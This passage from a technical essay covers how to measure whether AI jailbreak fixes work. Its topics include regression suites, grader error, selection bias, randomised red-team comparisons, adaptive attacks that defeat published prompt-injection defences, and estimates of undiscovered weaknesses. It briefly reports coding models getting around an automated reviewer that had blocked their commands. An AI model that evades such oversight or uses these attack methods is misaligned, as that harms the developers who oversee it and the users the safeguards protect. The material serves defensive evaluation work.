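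If the developers want answers within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, and allow for 100 questions and ten corrections, the explicit formula in the theorem requires about 14 million holdout prompts. Far fewer might be enough in practice, because the proof covers the worst case and doesn't minimize the sample size. A team with a few hundred prompts can still use the design, but it can't claim the guarantee.

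A simpler argument from the same paper does work at that scale. It relies on limiting the developers' feedback, and therefore what they can learn. Suppose someone outside the team tests each fix on a sealed set of n attack prompts and reveals only whether it passed, which requires every attack to fail. The developers may submit up to 20 versions and must stop at the first pass. The only versions they can submit are then their first attempt, the one they would build after one failure, and so on, up to 20. The chance that a version with a true attack success rate above p passes is at most 20 × (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, reducing this bound to 5% takes about 600 prompts.

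Checking 20 attempts requires only twice as many prompts as checking one. This calculation holds only if the keeper tells the developers nothing more than pass or fail. If the keeper also reveals which prompts got through, the developers can build far more candidate fixes in response.

Blum and Hardt (2015) address a similar problem in *The Ladder*. In machine-learning competitions, entrants who repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard can use small changes in the score to fit the test data. Under the Ladder method, the organiser releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again.

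With a margin of one percentage point, a developer whose best fix let through nine of 300 attacks would see 3%. A new candidate that let through seven would still show 3%, so the developer couldn't tell that it had blocked two more attacks. One that let through five would show 2%.

The Ladder guarantees only that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. The largest possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas under the method used by the competition site Kaggle it grows with the square root. Like Thresholdout, the Ladder assumes a random sample from a fixed population. If each entrant has a separate ladder, it also assumes that nobody enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same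 problem would arise if several teams in one company tuned fixes against the same prompts and shared their scores.

The Ladder's guarantee is also too weak for most red-team test sets. With 300 prompts, 20 submissions and a margin of one point, its error bound exceeds 100 percentage points. However, when Blum and Hardt deliberately tried to inflate a leaderboard in their experiments, the Ladder showed only a small bias, while the Kaggle method quickly became inaccurate. On real submissions from one Kaggle competition, the two methods gave very similar results because entrants had done little overfitting.

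Neither method accounts for attackers who adapt to the fix. Testing on a sealed set of last month's jailbreaks can show whether the developer fitted the fix to particular prompts, but not how well the fix will withstand new ones.

A small team can move each sealed prompt to the regression suite as soon as the developers see it, and replace it with a new one. The old prompt is still useful to check for an old weakness, but a pass is no longer evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar attacks.

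### Running the regression suite

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a regression suite, which it describes as a check that all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods "remain covered". It ran a new wave of automated red-teaming alongside the suite.

Prompts chosen because they beat an old model tend to favour the new one in a comparison, since the new model might score better simply by failing on different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cyber jailbreak test with a static set of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score lower because the prompts were written to defeat them.

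OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half of the prompts in each static test from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. If a model does well only against the attackers used in its training, its scores on the two halves should differ. Other developers could easily copy this design, since it needs only a second attack generator that the training team agrees not to use.

A regression suite should include legitimate requests as well as attacks, and developers should report the results for each separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 combines both in a single score for how often a model followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy. On difficult examples from real use, the score fell from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 to 92.8% for GPT-5.5, so the error rate doubled. On artificial examples, it rose slightly, from 97.3% to 97.5%. The fall might mean that GPT-5.5 helped with more harmful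 requests, refused more harmless ones, or both. The two problems need opposite fixes, and the combined score doesn't distinguish between them.

Developers also need to measure over-refusal on the whole target system, because users are interrupted whether the model or a monitor stops their task. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but it ran that comparison on the model without its system-level safeguards. It separately warned that the safeguards would at first cause users more friction than it ultimately intends, and would sometimes interrupt work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

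### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: an old jailbreak that still worked

One stored attack is enough to expose some failures. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, using harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when they asked directly. They then tried a jailbreak for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, that someone had shared publicly on social media. They used it without changing it, and it succeeded on 100% of the requests.

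Testers who used only direct requests would have concluded that the model was very safe, but a regression suite with this one public jailbreak would have shown within minutes that it wasn't. Struppek and colleagues estimated the attacker's effort at about 15 minutes, and the jailbroken model kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to address the known jailbreak. The test can't show whether DeepSeek never tried to fix it, tried and failed, or fixed it in an intermediate version and later reintroduced it. Only a replay against each intermediate version could distinguish these possibilities, which is a good reason to run the suite after every fix and not only before a release.

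The timing matters more for a model like this because DeepSeek published its weights. DeepSeek could still put a filter in front of its own online service, where Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. So for an open-weight model, the retest before release is the last one that can protect every user.

### Claude Fable 5: a fix to a disputed flaw

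Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its skill in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards meant to keep the public from using that skill. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

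On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new safeguards block the specific technique in over 99% of cases. This figure comes from a replay, the second step of the retest, but the announcement doesn't give the number of trials. Anthropic would have needed about 300 trials to support the figure with 95% confidence if the safeguards blocked every one, and more if they missed any. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

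The announcement gives no results for close or distant variants of the technique. These matter because the fix added a classifier to filter requests. As Tom's Hardware points out, Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report if a request reaches it. A retest therefore needs to measure how many other ways of asking would get past the classifier, which can't be done by replaying Amazon's method.

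*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by FAR.AI at the end of July, reports that Fable 5 withstood every attack FAR.AI's testers ran, and that they found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. This is reassuring about broad attacks on the safeguards, but less so about narrow ones like Amazon's, which might unlock only one kind of task.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. This is good practice because testers can't tell what a fix contributed from a result on the new version alone. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that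 the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model. Neither statement includes a success rate or a description of the attacks CAISI tried.

The fix also increased over-refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Blocked requests go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Because many people use the original model to write software, even a small increase could affect far more users than the original technique did.

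The parties disagreed about whether there was a flaw serious enough to justify the drawbacks of the fix. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. It had deliberately set its filters to block some work that was probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it argued that Amazon had got past them only within that margin. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios for its story *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

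People on the government side took the finding much more seriously. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a threat to national security. One source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official said other models weren't a comparable threat because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos.

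Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the particular outputs were not very dangerous, since anyone could have obtained them elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about the method used to get them. If the same method could also have drawn out work that only Mythos-level models can do, the problem was worse than the outputs in the report showed. Anthropic says that the method exposed no such capability. Testing it on harder tasks, against the old safeguards, would help settle whether it could have, but Anthropic's announcement includes no results from such a test.

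The dispute also shows that a retest needs an agreed definition of success before it starts. Blocking 99% of Amazon's requests is a successful fix if they were an early stage of an attack, but mostly over-refusal if they were legitimate defensive work. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which might prevent some disputes like this.

### GPT-5.5: an unverified final version

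AISI built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and nobody disputed the finding. The jailbreak worked even in long conversations where the model used tools. OpenAI says a configuration issue in the version it provided for testing kept AISI from verifying the updated safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI also blamed a configuration issue.

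The retest failed at its last step, which left open the most important question, whether the updates worked. They may have worked well, but the outside testers who had found the jailbreak couldn't confirm this, and OpenAI's card gives no result for that jailbreak against the final configuration.

OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. This is useful evidence that its updates fixed some known vulnerabilities, but it can't replace a retest of the institute's attack, because safeguards can stop many narrower jailbreaks and still miss a universal one.

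The biological tests on the same model show why it matters that every layer is in place. Expert testers could still get the GPT-5.5 model itself to give prohibited help, but a separate classifier recognised the high-priority jailbreaks, and OpenAI says the complete system blocked them. If someone had disabled that classifier by mistake, or set its threshold too high, the system would have been vulnerable again. Testers who use the wrong configuration may therefore conclude that a good fix doesn't work or that a weak release is safe.

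Configuration mistakes are easy to miss, even for a developer testing its own system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and corrected its published scores on a set of health tests on 22 September because the original runs were misconfigured. Those tests did not involve jailbreaks, but the same kind of mistake could affect a safeguard test.

A developer can catch many such problems with a few known probes. Before outside testers begin, the developer sends the test system one attack that the latest filter should stop and one harmless request that it should allow. If either gives the wrong result, the test system probably isn't the intended version. The developer should also record the exact model, instructions, filter versions, thresholds and account settings, then compare that record with the system it releases. Repeating the known probes on the live system takes a few minutes and may reveal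 a difference that the record missed.

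## Comparing rounds when the system and the attackers have both changed

Suppose that 9% of probes succeeded in round 1 of the invented campaign and 3% in round 2. The developer fixed 30 weaknesses between the rounds, which may well explain the fall. But the testers in round 2 might have reused probes chosen because they worked on version 1, been less skilled than the first team, or had less access to the system. The developer might also have changed the grader or the policy that defines a success.

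The same changes can hide an improvement. If the success rate had stayed at 9%, the fixes might have done nothing, or a stronger team might have offset their effect.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates make a mistake similar to comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. That comparison would be misleading however many patients took part. Attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the testers measure each one accurately.

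### Scoring both rounds in the same way

With 1,000 answers to score, testers often use another language model as the grader. Let α be the true attack success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

s × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, but it measures 46% for the first and 60% for the second because it makes different mistakes on each. Their figures imply that it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

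A fix can cause such a difference by changing how a model refuses. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of answering safely that two graders often scored as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. If a fix taught a model to answer like that, the measured attack success rate could rise while the true rate fell.

Wrongly counted failures matter most when few attacks succeed. If the grader in the invented campaign recognised 90% of successes and miscounted 2% of failures, the developer could recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

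α = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

The true rate would then have fallen from 8.0% to 1.1%, a much steeper drop than from 9% to 3%. To use this correction, the developer needs people to check a sample of answers from each version, because the grader's error rates may differ between versions.

A change of policy is easier to deal with. If the developer decides after round 1 that some reported answers were acceptable, the success rate will fall without any fix. The developer can correct for this by keeping the full answers from both rounds and rescoring them all with the same grader and policy.

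OpenAI warns in its card for GPT-6 Astra that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the new scores directly with those in earlier cards. For example, one test in the card measures how often a coding model tries to get around an automated reviewer that has blocked one of its commands. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on a slightly updated version that OpenAI added later in September. Some of the difference may be chance. Even so, anyone who compared a new model's 6% on the updated test with Sol's original 5% would think the new model was worse.

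Rounds also need the same rule for repeated tries, because testers usually count how many prohibited requests the system eventually answered, not how many individual tries succeeded. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries and a 98% chance in 392.

If a developer allows ten tries per request in one round and 50 in the next, the attack success rate could rise a lot even if the system hasn't changed. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published experiment in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and the older method GCG scored 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and GCG had one. They also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. An earlier study,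 which used a different grader, had reported 31% for a single try at the same requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods.

### Attacks chosen because they worked

Testers naturally keep the attacks that succeed. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks against version 1, each with a 10% chance of success. About 100 succeed, and the tester stores those. The developer then makes a fix that does nothing, and the tester reruns the stored attacks. Each still has a 10% chance of success, so about ten succeed. The fix seems to have cut the stored attacks' success rate from 100% to 10%.

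The stored attacks were no better than the other 900. They had succeeded by chance, and most failed when they were tried again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The effect is smaller if some attacks really are better than others. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 always succeed and the other 950 succeed 5% of the time. About 98 get through on the first run, about 48 of them by luck. If the testers rerun those 98 against the same system, the 50 reliable attacks succeed again, along with two or three of the lucky ones, for a success rate of about 54%. In general, the expected rate on the rerun is the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is the true success rate of each attack in the original set.

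In both examples, about 10% of the attacks succeed on the first run, so a tester can't tell from that run how much luck was involved. To compare the versions fairly, the tester has to rerun the stored attacks on both versions and compare the two reruns. The tester also mustn't use the rerun on version 1 to discard attacks. If every attack has a 10% chance and the tester keeps only the ten that worked twice, about one of them will work a third time.

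The stored successes also include failed attacks that the grader wrongly marked as successful. If 2% of attacks succeed and the grader wrongly marks another 2% as successful, about half of the stored attacks never worked.

A rerun removes the effect of luck, but a system that the attackers weren't targeting still has an advantage. An attack may work reliably on version 1 because it exploits a quirk of that version. Almost any other system would do better against that attack, even one that is no more secure overall.

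Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this problem in tests of reading and common sense in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They took four existing tests and removed the questions that a language model could easily answer, using each of 18 models in turn. Filtering with a stronger model generally left questions that were harder for all the models. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. But the ranking of the models depended on which one did the filtering, and a model scored much lower when the filtering model shared its pretrained base.

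Human annotators were also more likely to have disagreed on the remaining questions. Stored attacks may have the same problem if many of them produced borderline answers, because a slight change in the grader could then turn many successes into failures.

### Testing every attack set on every version

The developer can separate many of these effects by keeping version 1 running and testing each set of attacks on both versions. In the invented example below, testers developed one set of attacks against version 1 and, after the fix, another against version 2. They then ran every attack once on each version, using the same grader and not counting earlier results.

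| Attack set | Success on version 1 | Success on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found on version 1 | 70% | 4% |
| Built against version 2 | 50% | 35% |

The 70% is the baseline for the old attacks. All of them had succeeded once, so without the rerun the developer would have used 100% as the baseline and credited the fix with another 30 points of improvement that were due to luck.

The 4% shows that the fix works against the attacks the testers reported. The fall from 70% to 4% can't be luck, because both figures come from fresh runs. The comparison still favours version 2, because the testers chose these attacks for their success on version 1 and the developer then used them to make the fix.

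The 35% shows that once attackers adapt to version 2, it is much easier to break than the 4% suggests. But the 35% alone doesn't show whether the fix made the system more secure.

To judge whether the fix blocked more than the reported attacks, the developer needs the new attacks' 50% success rate on version 1. This figure is the most likely to be missing, because getting it means running new attacks on an old system. The attackers designed the new attacks to beat version 2, which biases the comparison against that version. The attacks still work better on version 1, so the fix seems to have done more than block the reported attacks.

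The fix cut success by 94% for the old attacks and by 30% for the new ones. Its effect on attacks that favour neither version is probably between these two figures, though it could fall outside them. To look for such attacks, the developer could collect some that people built against a different company's model.

If the bottom row had shown the new attacks succeeding 35% of the time on both versions, there would be little sign that the fix had done anything beyond blocking the old attacks. If the new attacks had succeeded 35% of the time on version 2 and only 5% on version 1, the fix might have opened a new weakness, or the attackers might have found a quirk specific to version 2.

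Small sets of attacks can't support such fine distinctions. With 100 attacks in the bottom row, the difference of 15 points has a margin of error of about 14 points if the developer treats the two columns as independent samples. Because the same attacks ran on both versions, the developer can usually get a more precise answer by counting the attacks that worked on only one version.

The table is also impossible to complete if the developer has overwritten version 1. The developer needs to have kept the whole target system, not only a copy of the old model.

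### Separating the system from the attackers

Comparing the 70% with the 35% has the advantage that each version faces attacks made for it. But the attackers in the second round may have spent weeks practising on version 1 and reading about the fixes, which would make version 2 look weaker than it is. Both figures are also shares of the attacks that the testers kept, so they would be the same whether finding those attacks had taken 1,000 attempts or 10,000.

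To measure how much harder version 2 is to attack than version 1, the developer can bring in testers who have seen neither, such as a held-out team, and randomly assign each tester to one version. All testers should work during the same weeks, with the same tools, access, time and number of tries. The developer then compares the share of attempts that succeed against each version, counting every attempt and not only the attacks the testers keep.

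Random assignment matters because testers' skill varies so much. A manager who assigns people by judgement may put the best testers on the new version, since the company is about to release it. Testing both versions at the same time matters because attackers share new methods publicly, so a team that starts a month later may know more of them.

The attackers also shouldn't know which version they face. Attackers who know they have the old version might start with jailbreaks already published for it, or try less hard because breaking it again would prove little. Those who know they have the new version might give up early after hearing that it is very secure, or try harder for the prestige of breaking it. The people who score the answers shouldn't know the version either, especially in borderline cases.

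It can be hard to hide from attackers which version they are testing. If version 2 has a new refusal message, an attacker may recognise the version after one probe. The developer can use the same message for both versions, as long as this doesn't alter the safeguards.

The number of attackers matters more than the number of probes. If five people attack each version with 200 probes apiece, one exceptional tester can decide the result, even though each version has received 1,000 probes.

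Having everyone attack both versions in random order would reduce this problem, but people would use what they learned on one version against the other. Random order balances this only if the learning helps equally in both directions. In the table above, attacks built against version 2 often work on version 1, but attacks built against version 1 rarely work on version 2. People who started with version 2 would therefore have a large advantage when they moved to version 1, making version 1 look weaker than it is.

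A randomised test shows how much the system has improved against equally prepared attackers, but it doesn't account for what real attackers have learned in the meantime. So the developer still needs results from experienced testers to know how secure the system is now.

### GPT-6 Astra's static and adaptive tests

OpenAI's static jailbreak evaluation of Astra uses prompts that attacking models wrote to beat earlier GPT models, so it is like the top row of the table. It covers biological, violent and cyber misuse, and leaves out the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI uses in production.

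The choice of prompts explains part of the gap between Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on the cyber prompts and Sol's 59%. OpenAI attributes Astra's high refusal rates to better robustness training. That is probably at least partly right, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much the training helped.

Taking half of the prompts from an attacker not used for training doesn't remove this bias. That attacker was also meant to beat older models, so the selection of prompts still favours Astra. To correct for that, OpenAI would need to collect prompts written to beat Astra and run them on the older models too.

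Its multi-turn evaluation comes closer. Automated attackers hold a conversation with each model and adapt to its answers. If the attackers get n attempts, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that were not used in its training and were quite different from those that were.

This is better evidence than the static test because every model faced attacks adapted to its own answers. Automated attackers can also start each test without any memory of the last one, which people can't do. But OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises, so their methods may still be partly selected for working on older models.

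OpenAI also reports results on 1,810 indirect prompt injections from contests run by the security company Gray Swan. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, before outside red-teamers received Sol in June, so the contestants probably weren't targeting either model. That makes this static comparison fairer than one based on attacks against Sol. However, OpenAI says the Astra checkpoint's safeguards were enabled but doesn't say whether Sol's were.

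### Twelve defences retested with adaptive attacks

A developer who skips the adaptive test can badly overestimate a defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their designers had typically tested them on fixed sets of known attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that they hadn't adapted to the defence.

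For each defence, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, picked an automated method they thought likely to work. Each method proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempts. These automated attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defended systems.

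The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was similar for very different kinds of defence. Two methods that reword or mark up the model's instructions had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that try to detect attacks, the most resistant let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

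Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand because an automated search can learn to fool the grader instead of the defence. They also caution that their numbers aren't necessarily comparable across defences, since they followed each defence's original test procedure. They gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. A defence that fails 95% of the time in these tests may still stop casual attackers, as they acknowledge for filters.

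Their results also show how much a change of attacker can matter. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time against a defence called MELON without knowing how it worked, and 95% with full details. In a selected group of other test cases, the search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants in all of them. The contestants had an advantage in numbers, since a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Still, a developer who used contestants in round 1 and an automated search in round 2 could see the success rate fall by 31 percentage points without having changed the system.

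Adaptive tests also vary in quality. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences against inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. The designers had already attempted adaptive tests, but the paper's attacks got past all 13 defences. The 35% in the invented table is likewise only what one group of attackers achieved, and a better group might achieve more.

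### RATION: one defence tested adaptively, the others not

Comparisons between systems can go wrong in the same way as comparisons between rounds. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that the AI company Perplexity developed with university researchers to protect AI agents from indirect prompt injection. RATION limits what an agent can do with its tools, partly by tracking how much risk the agent's actions have accumulated during a task.

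Du and colleagues tested RATION and several other defences on simulated telecom tasks. They used the benchmark's fixed attacks, then two automated methods that could make up to 200 runs per task against RATION and learn from each. They replayed the resulting attacks on the other defences without adapting them further. The table compares RATION with Tool Filter, which restricts the tools available to the agent.

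| Attacks | No defence | Tool Filter | RATION | RATION after a further fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's fixed attacks | 42.3% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, adapted to RATION | 64.5% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Search, adapted to RATION | 42.2% | 14.5% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

In the last row, Tool Filter appears slightly more secure than RATION, but the search had learned from RATION's responses and not from Tool Filter's. The percentages suggest there were about 166 tasks, so the difference is only about two successful attacks. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate how vulnerable the other defences are.

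The PAIR results are easier to interpret. RATION did better than Tool Filter even though the attacks were built to beat RATION, and an attacker who adapted to Tool Filter could presumably do at least as well as the replayed attacks did. Tool Filter also makes agents much less useful. Under the benchmark's fixed attacks, agents completed 16.2% of their users' tasks with Tool Filter and 79.2% with RATION.

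Comparing figures from different tests would be even less fair. Du and colleagues found that only 3.4% of fixed attacks got past MELON on AgentDojo, another benchmark, which makes it look much safer than RATION, at 15.7% under adaptive search. But on the telecom tasks, 40.4% of the attacks adapted to RATION got past MELON as well, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken MELON at least 76% of the time with attacks adapted to it. Ranking defences by their published figures would put designers who test their own work thoroughly at a disadvantage.

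Du and colleagues also completed a small cycle of testing and fixing. All the successful adaptive attacks on RATION had altered the descriptions that tell the agent what its tools do, which RATION's designers had assumed an attacker couldn't change. Du and colleagues added a safeguard that restores the trusted descriptions, then ran both automated methods again so that the attacks could adapt to the fix. Each method's success rate fell to 1.2%.

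This is much better evidence than a replay of the old attacks would have been. The same automated methods attacked the system before and after the fix, so a change in the attackers' skill probably doesn't explain the fall. But human attackers might find something that both methods missed, as the contestants did in the cases that Nasr and colleagues' search failed to break.

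## Estimating how many weaknesses are still unfound

After round 1, the developer in the invented campaign knows of 30 weaknesses in version 1 and wants to know how many others there are. One clue is how often testers found the same weakness more than once. If they keep finding the same ones, they have probably found most of what their methods can reach, but if most weaknesses have turned up only once, there are probably many more. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest, and software testers have borrowed their formulas.

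The formulas require a record of repeat findings. Suppose 90 of the 1,000 probes succeeded and the testers grouped these successes into the 30 weaknesses. They saw 12 weaknesses once, six twice and the other 12 at least three times. The testers worked in two teams. Team A found 20 weaknesses and team B found 18, including eight that team A also found.

### Deciding what counts as one weakness

All of these numbers except the 90 depend on how the testers group their findings. A practical rule is to group two findings if a single fix would probably stop both. By this rule, the ten foreign-language requests that got past an English-only filter are one weakness if the developer plans to retrain the filter on many languages, but ten if it plans to write a separate blocklist for each language. Testers could also group findings by attack method or type of harm, which would give different counts.

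The same choice comes up in fuzzing, which is software testing in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each input as an animal caught by a biologist and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. The tester decides what counts as a species to suit the goal, such as each path through the code or each place where the program crashes. Software then assigns each input to its species by a fixed rule. Red-teamers usually have to rely on human judgement for this step, so their estimates have a source of error that fuzzing largely avoids.

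Vulnerabilities in ordinary code are also easier to group, because maintainers can often trace several reports to the same faulty lines. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of language models that search code for vulnerabilities, counts 265 separate root causes. Testers can seldom locate the cause of a jailbreak so precisely. Two people should therefore group the findings without seeing each other's work, and the developer should calculate every estimate from both groupings.

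### Listed risks and unlisted weaknesses

Developers often report how much of a written list their tests cover. If a policy names 40 prohibited uses and testers send 25 probes about each, they have covered the whole list with 1,000 probes. This is worth doing because it keeps testers from forgetting a subject. But the English-only filter could affect all 40 uses, and the testers would miss it if they wrote every probe in English.

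In fuzzing, a tester can count the statements in a program and calculate what share of them the inputs have reached. The number of possible paths through the program is usually unknown, so the tester can only estimate the share of paths reached. Red-teamers have the same problem with weaknesses in an AI system, and have to estimate the total before they can calculate what share they have found.

Even a good estimate covers only weaknesses that the current testing could reach. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. In the Facebook experiment, for example, nobody could have used findings from isolated messages to estimate how many weaknesses would appear in replies within a conversation.

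### The chance that the next probe finds something new

The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of weaknesses seen exactly once by the number of probes:

12 / 1,000 = 1.2%.

The estimated chance that the next probe will reveal a new weakness is about 1.2%. At that rate, the testers would need about 83 more probes, on average, to find one.

Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it that Good later forgot. One simple argument starts by shuffling the records of all 1,000 probes and reading them in the new order. The last record reveals a weakness not found in the other 999 only if that weakness is one of the 12 that testers saw once. The chance of that is 12 in 1,000, and one more probe of the same kind should have about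 the same chance of revealing a new weakness.

The argument holds even if some weaknesses are easier to find than others, but every probe must come from the same mixture of attacks and test the same version. The 1.2% therefore describes version 1 before the developer fixes anything.

Dividing instead by the 90 successful probes gives 13%, the estimated chance that the next successful probe will exploit a new weakness. Both figures are useful, but a developer who compares 1.2% from one round with 13% from another will badly misread the trend.

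Because only 12 weaknesses were seen exactly once, the estimate is imprecise. A common large-sample approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.2% to 2.2%, but it may be unreliable with a count as small as 12. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any mixture of common and rare items. With 1,000 probes, the guarantee is only that the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing accuracy to within one point would take more than 250,000 probes.

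*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the same formula for deciding whether to release software. The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In its simulation of 25 reports drawn from 20 equally common defects, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples, so a developer who treated it as an upper bound would have been wrong in the other 47%.

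The formula needs a record of every time testers found a weakness, not a list with one entry per weakness. Many teams delete duplicate reports to keep their records tidy. If the invented team did this, all 30 weaknesses would appear to have been found only once, and the estimate would rise from 1.2% to 3%.

### A minimum for the total

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of weaknesses, including those already found. If S is the number found, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the estimate is

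S + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 30 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 42.

The exact formula multiplies the added term by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of probes, but with 1,000 probes this makes almost no difference.

The formula can be derived by assuming that every rare weakness turns up λ times per round on average. The chance of not seeing a given weakness in a round is then about e^(−λ), the chance of seeing it once is about λe^(−λ), and the chance of seeing it twice is about λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second chance and dividing by double the third gives the first. Squaring the number of weaknesses seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice therefore estimates how many the testers missed.

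In round 1, the number of weaknesses found once was double the number found twice, which fits an average of one appearance per weakness per round. At that average, a weakness is as likely to be missed as to be found once, so about 12 should still be unfound. If the testers sent another 1,000 similar probes to an unchanged version 1, each of these would have a 63% chance of being found, so the testers could expect to find seven or eight more.

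Some real weaknesses are harder to find than others, which makes the Chao1 estimate too low. Suppose that version 1 also had 200 obscure weaknesses, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning up on any probe. The testers would find about two of them in 1,000 probes. The estimate would rise from 42 to about 48, while the true total would rise from 42 to 242. The developer should therefore read the result as "probably at least 42", and even that ignores random error in the estimate.

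A developer may care most about severe weaknesses, but there are usually too few to support a good estimate. If five of the 30 were severe, and testers had seen four of them once and none twice, the formula would divide by zero. A standard alternative adds f₁ × (f₁ − 1)/2 to the number found, which gives 5 + 6 = 11. It is also hard to decide which weaknesses are severe. The models in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* rated 91 of the 265 root causes as high or critical, but feedback from the maintainers suggested that the ratings were typically too high.

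### Comparing what two teams found

Capture-recapture gets its name from ecology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population was in the first. Software engineers have applied the same method to faults that independent inspectors find.

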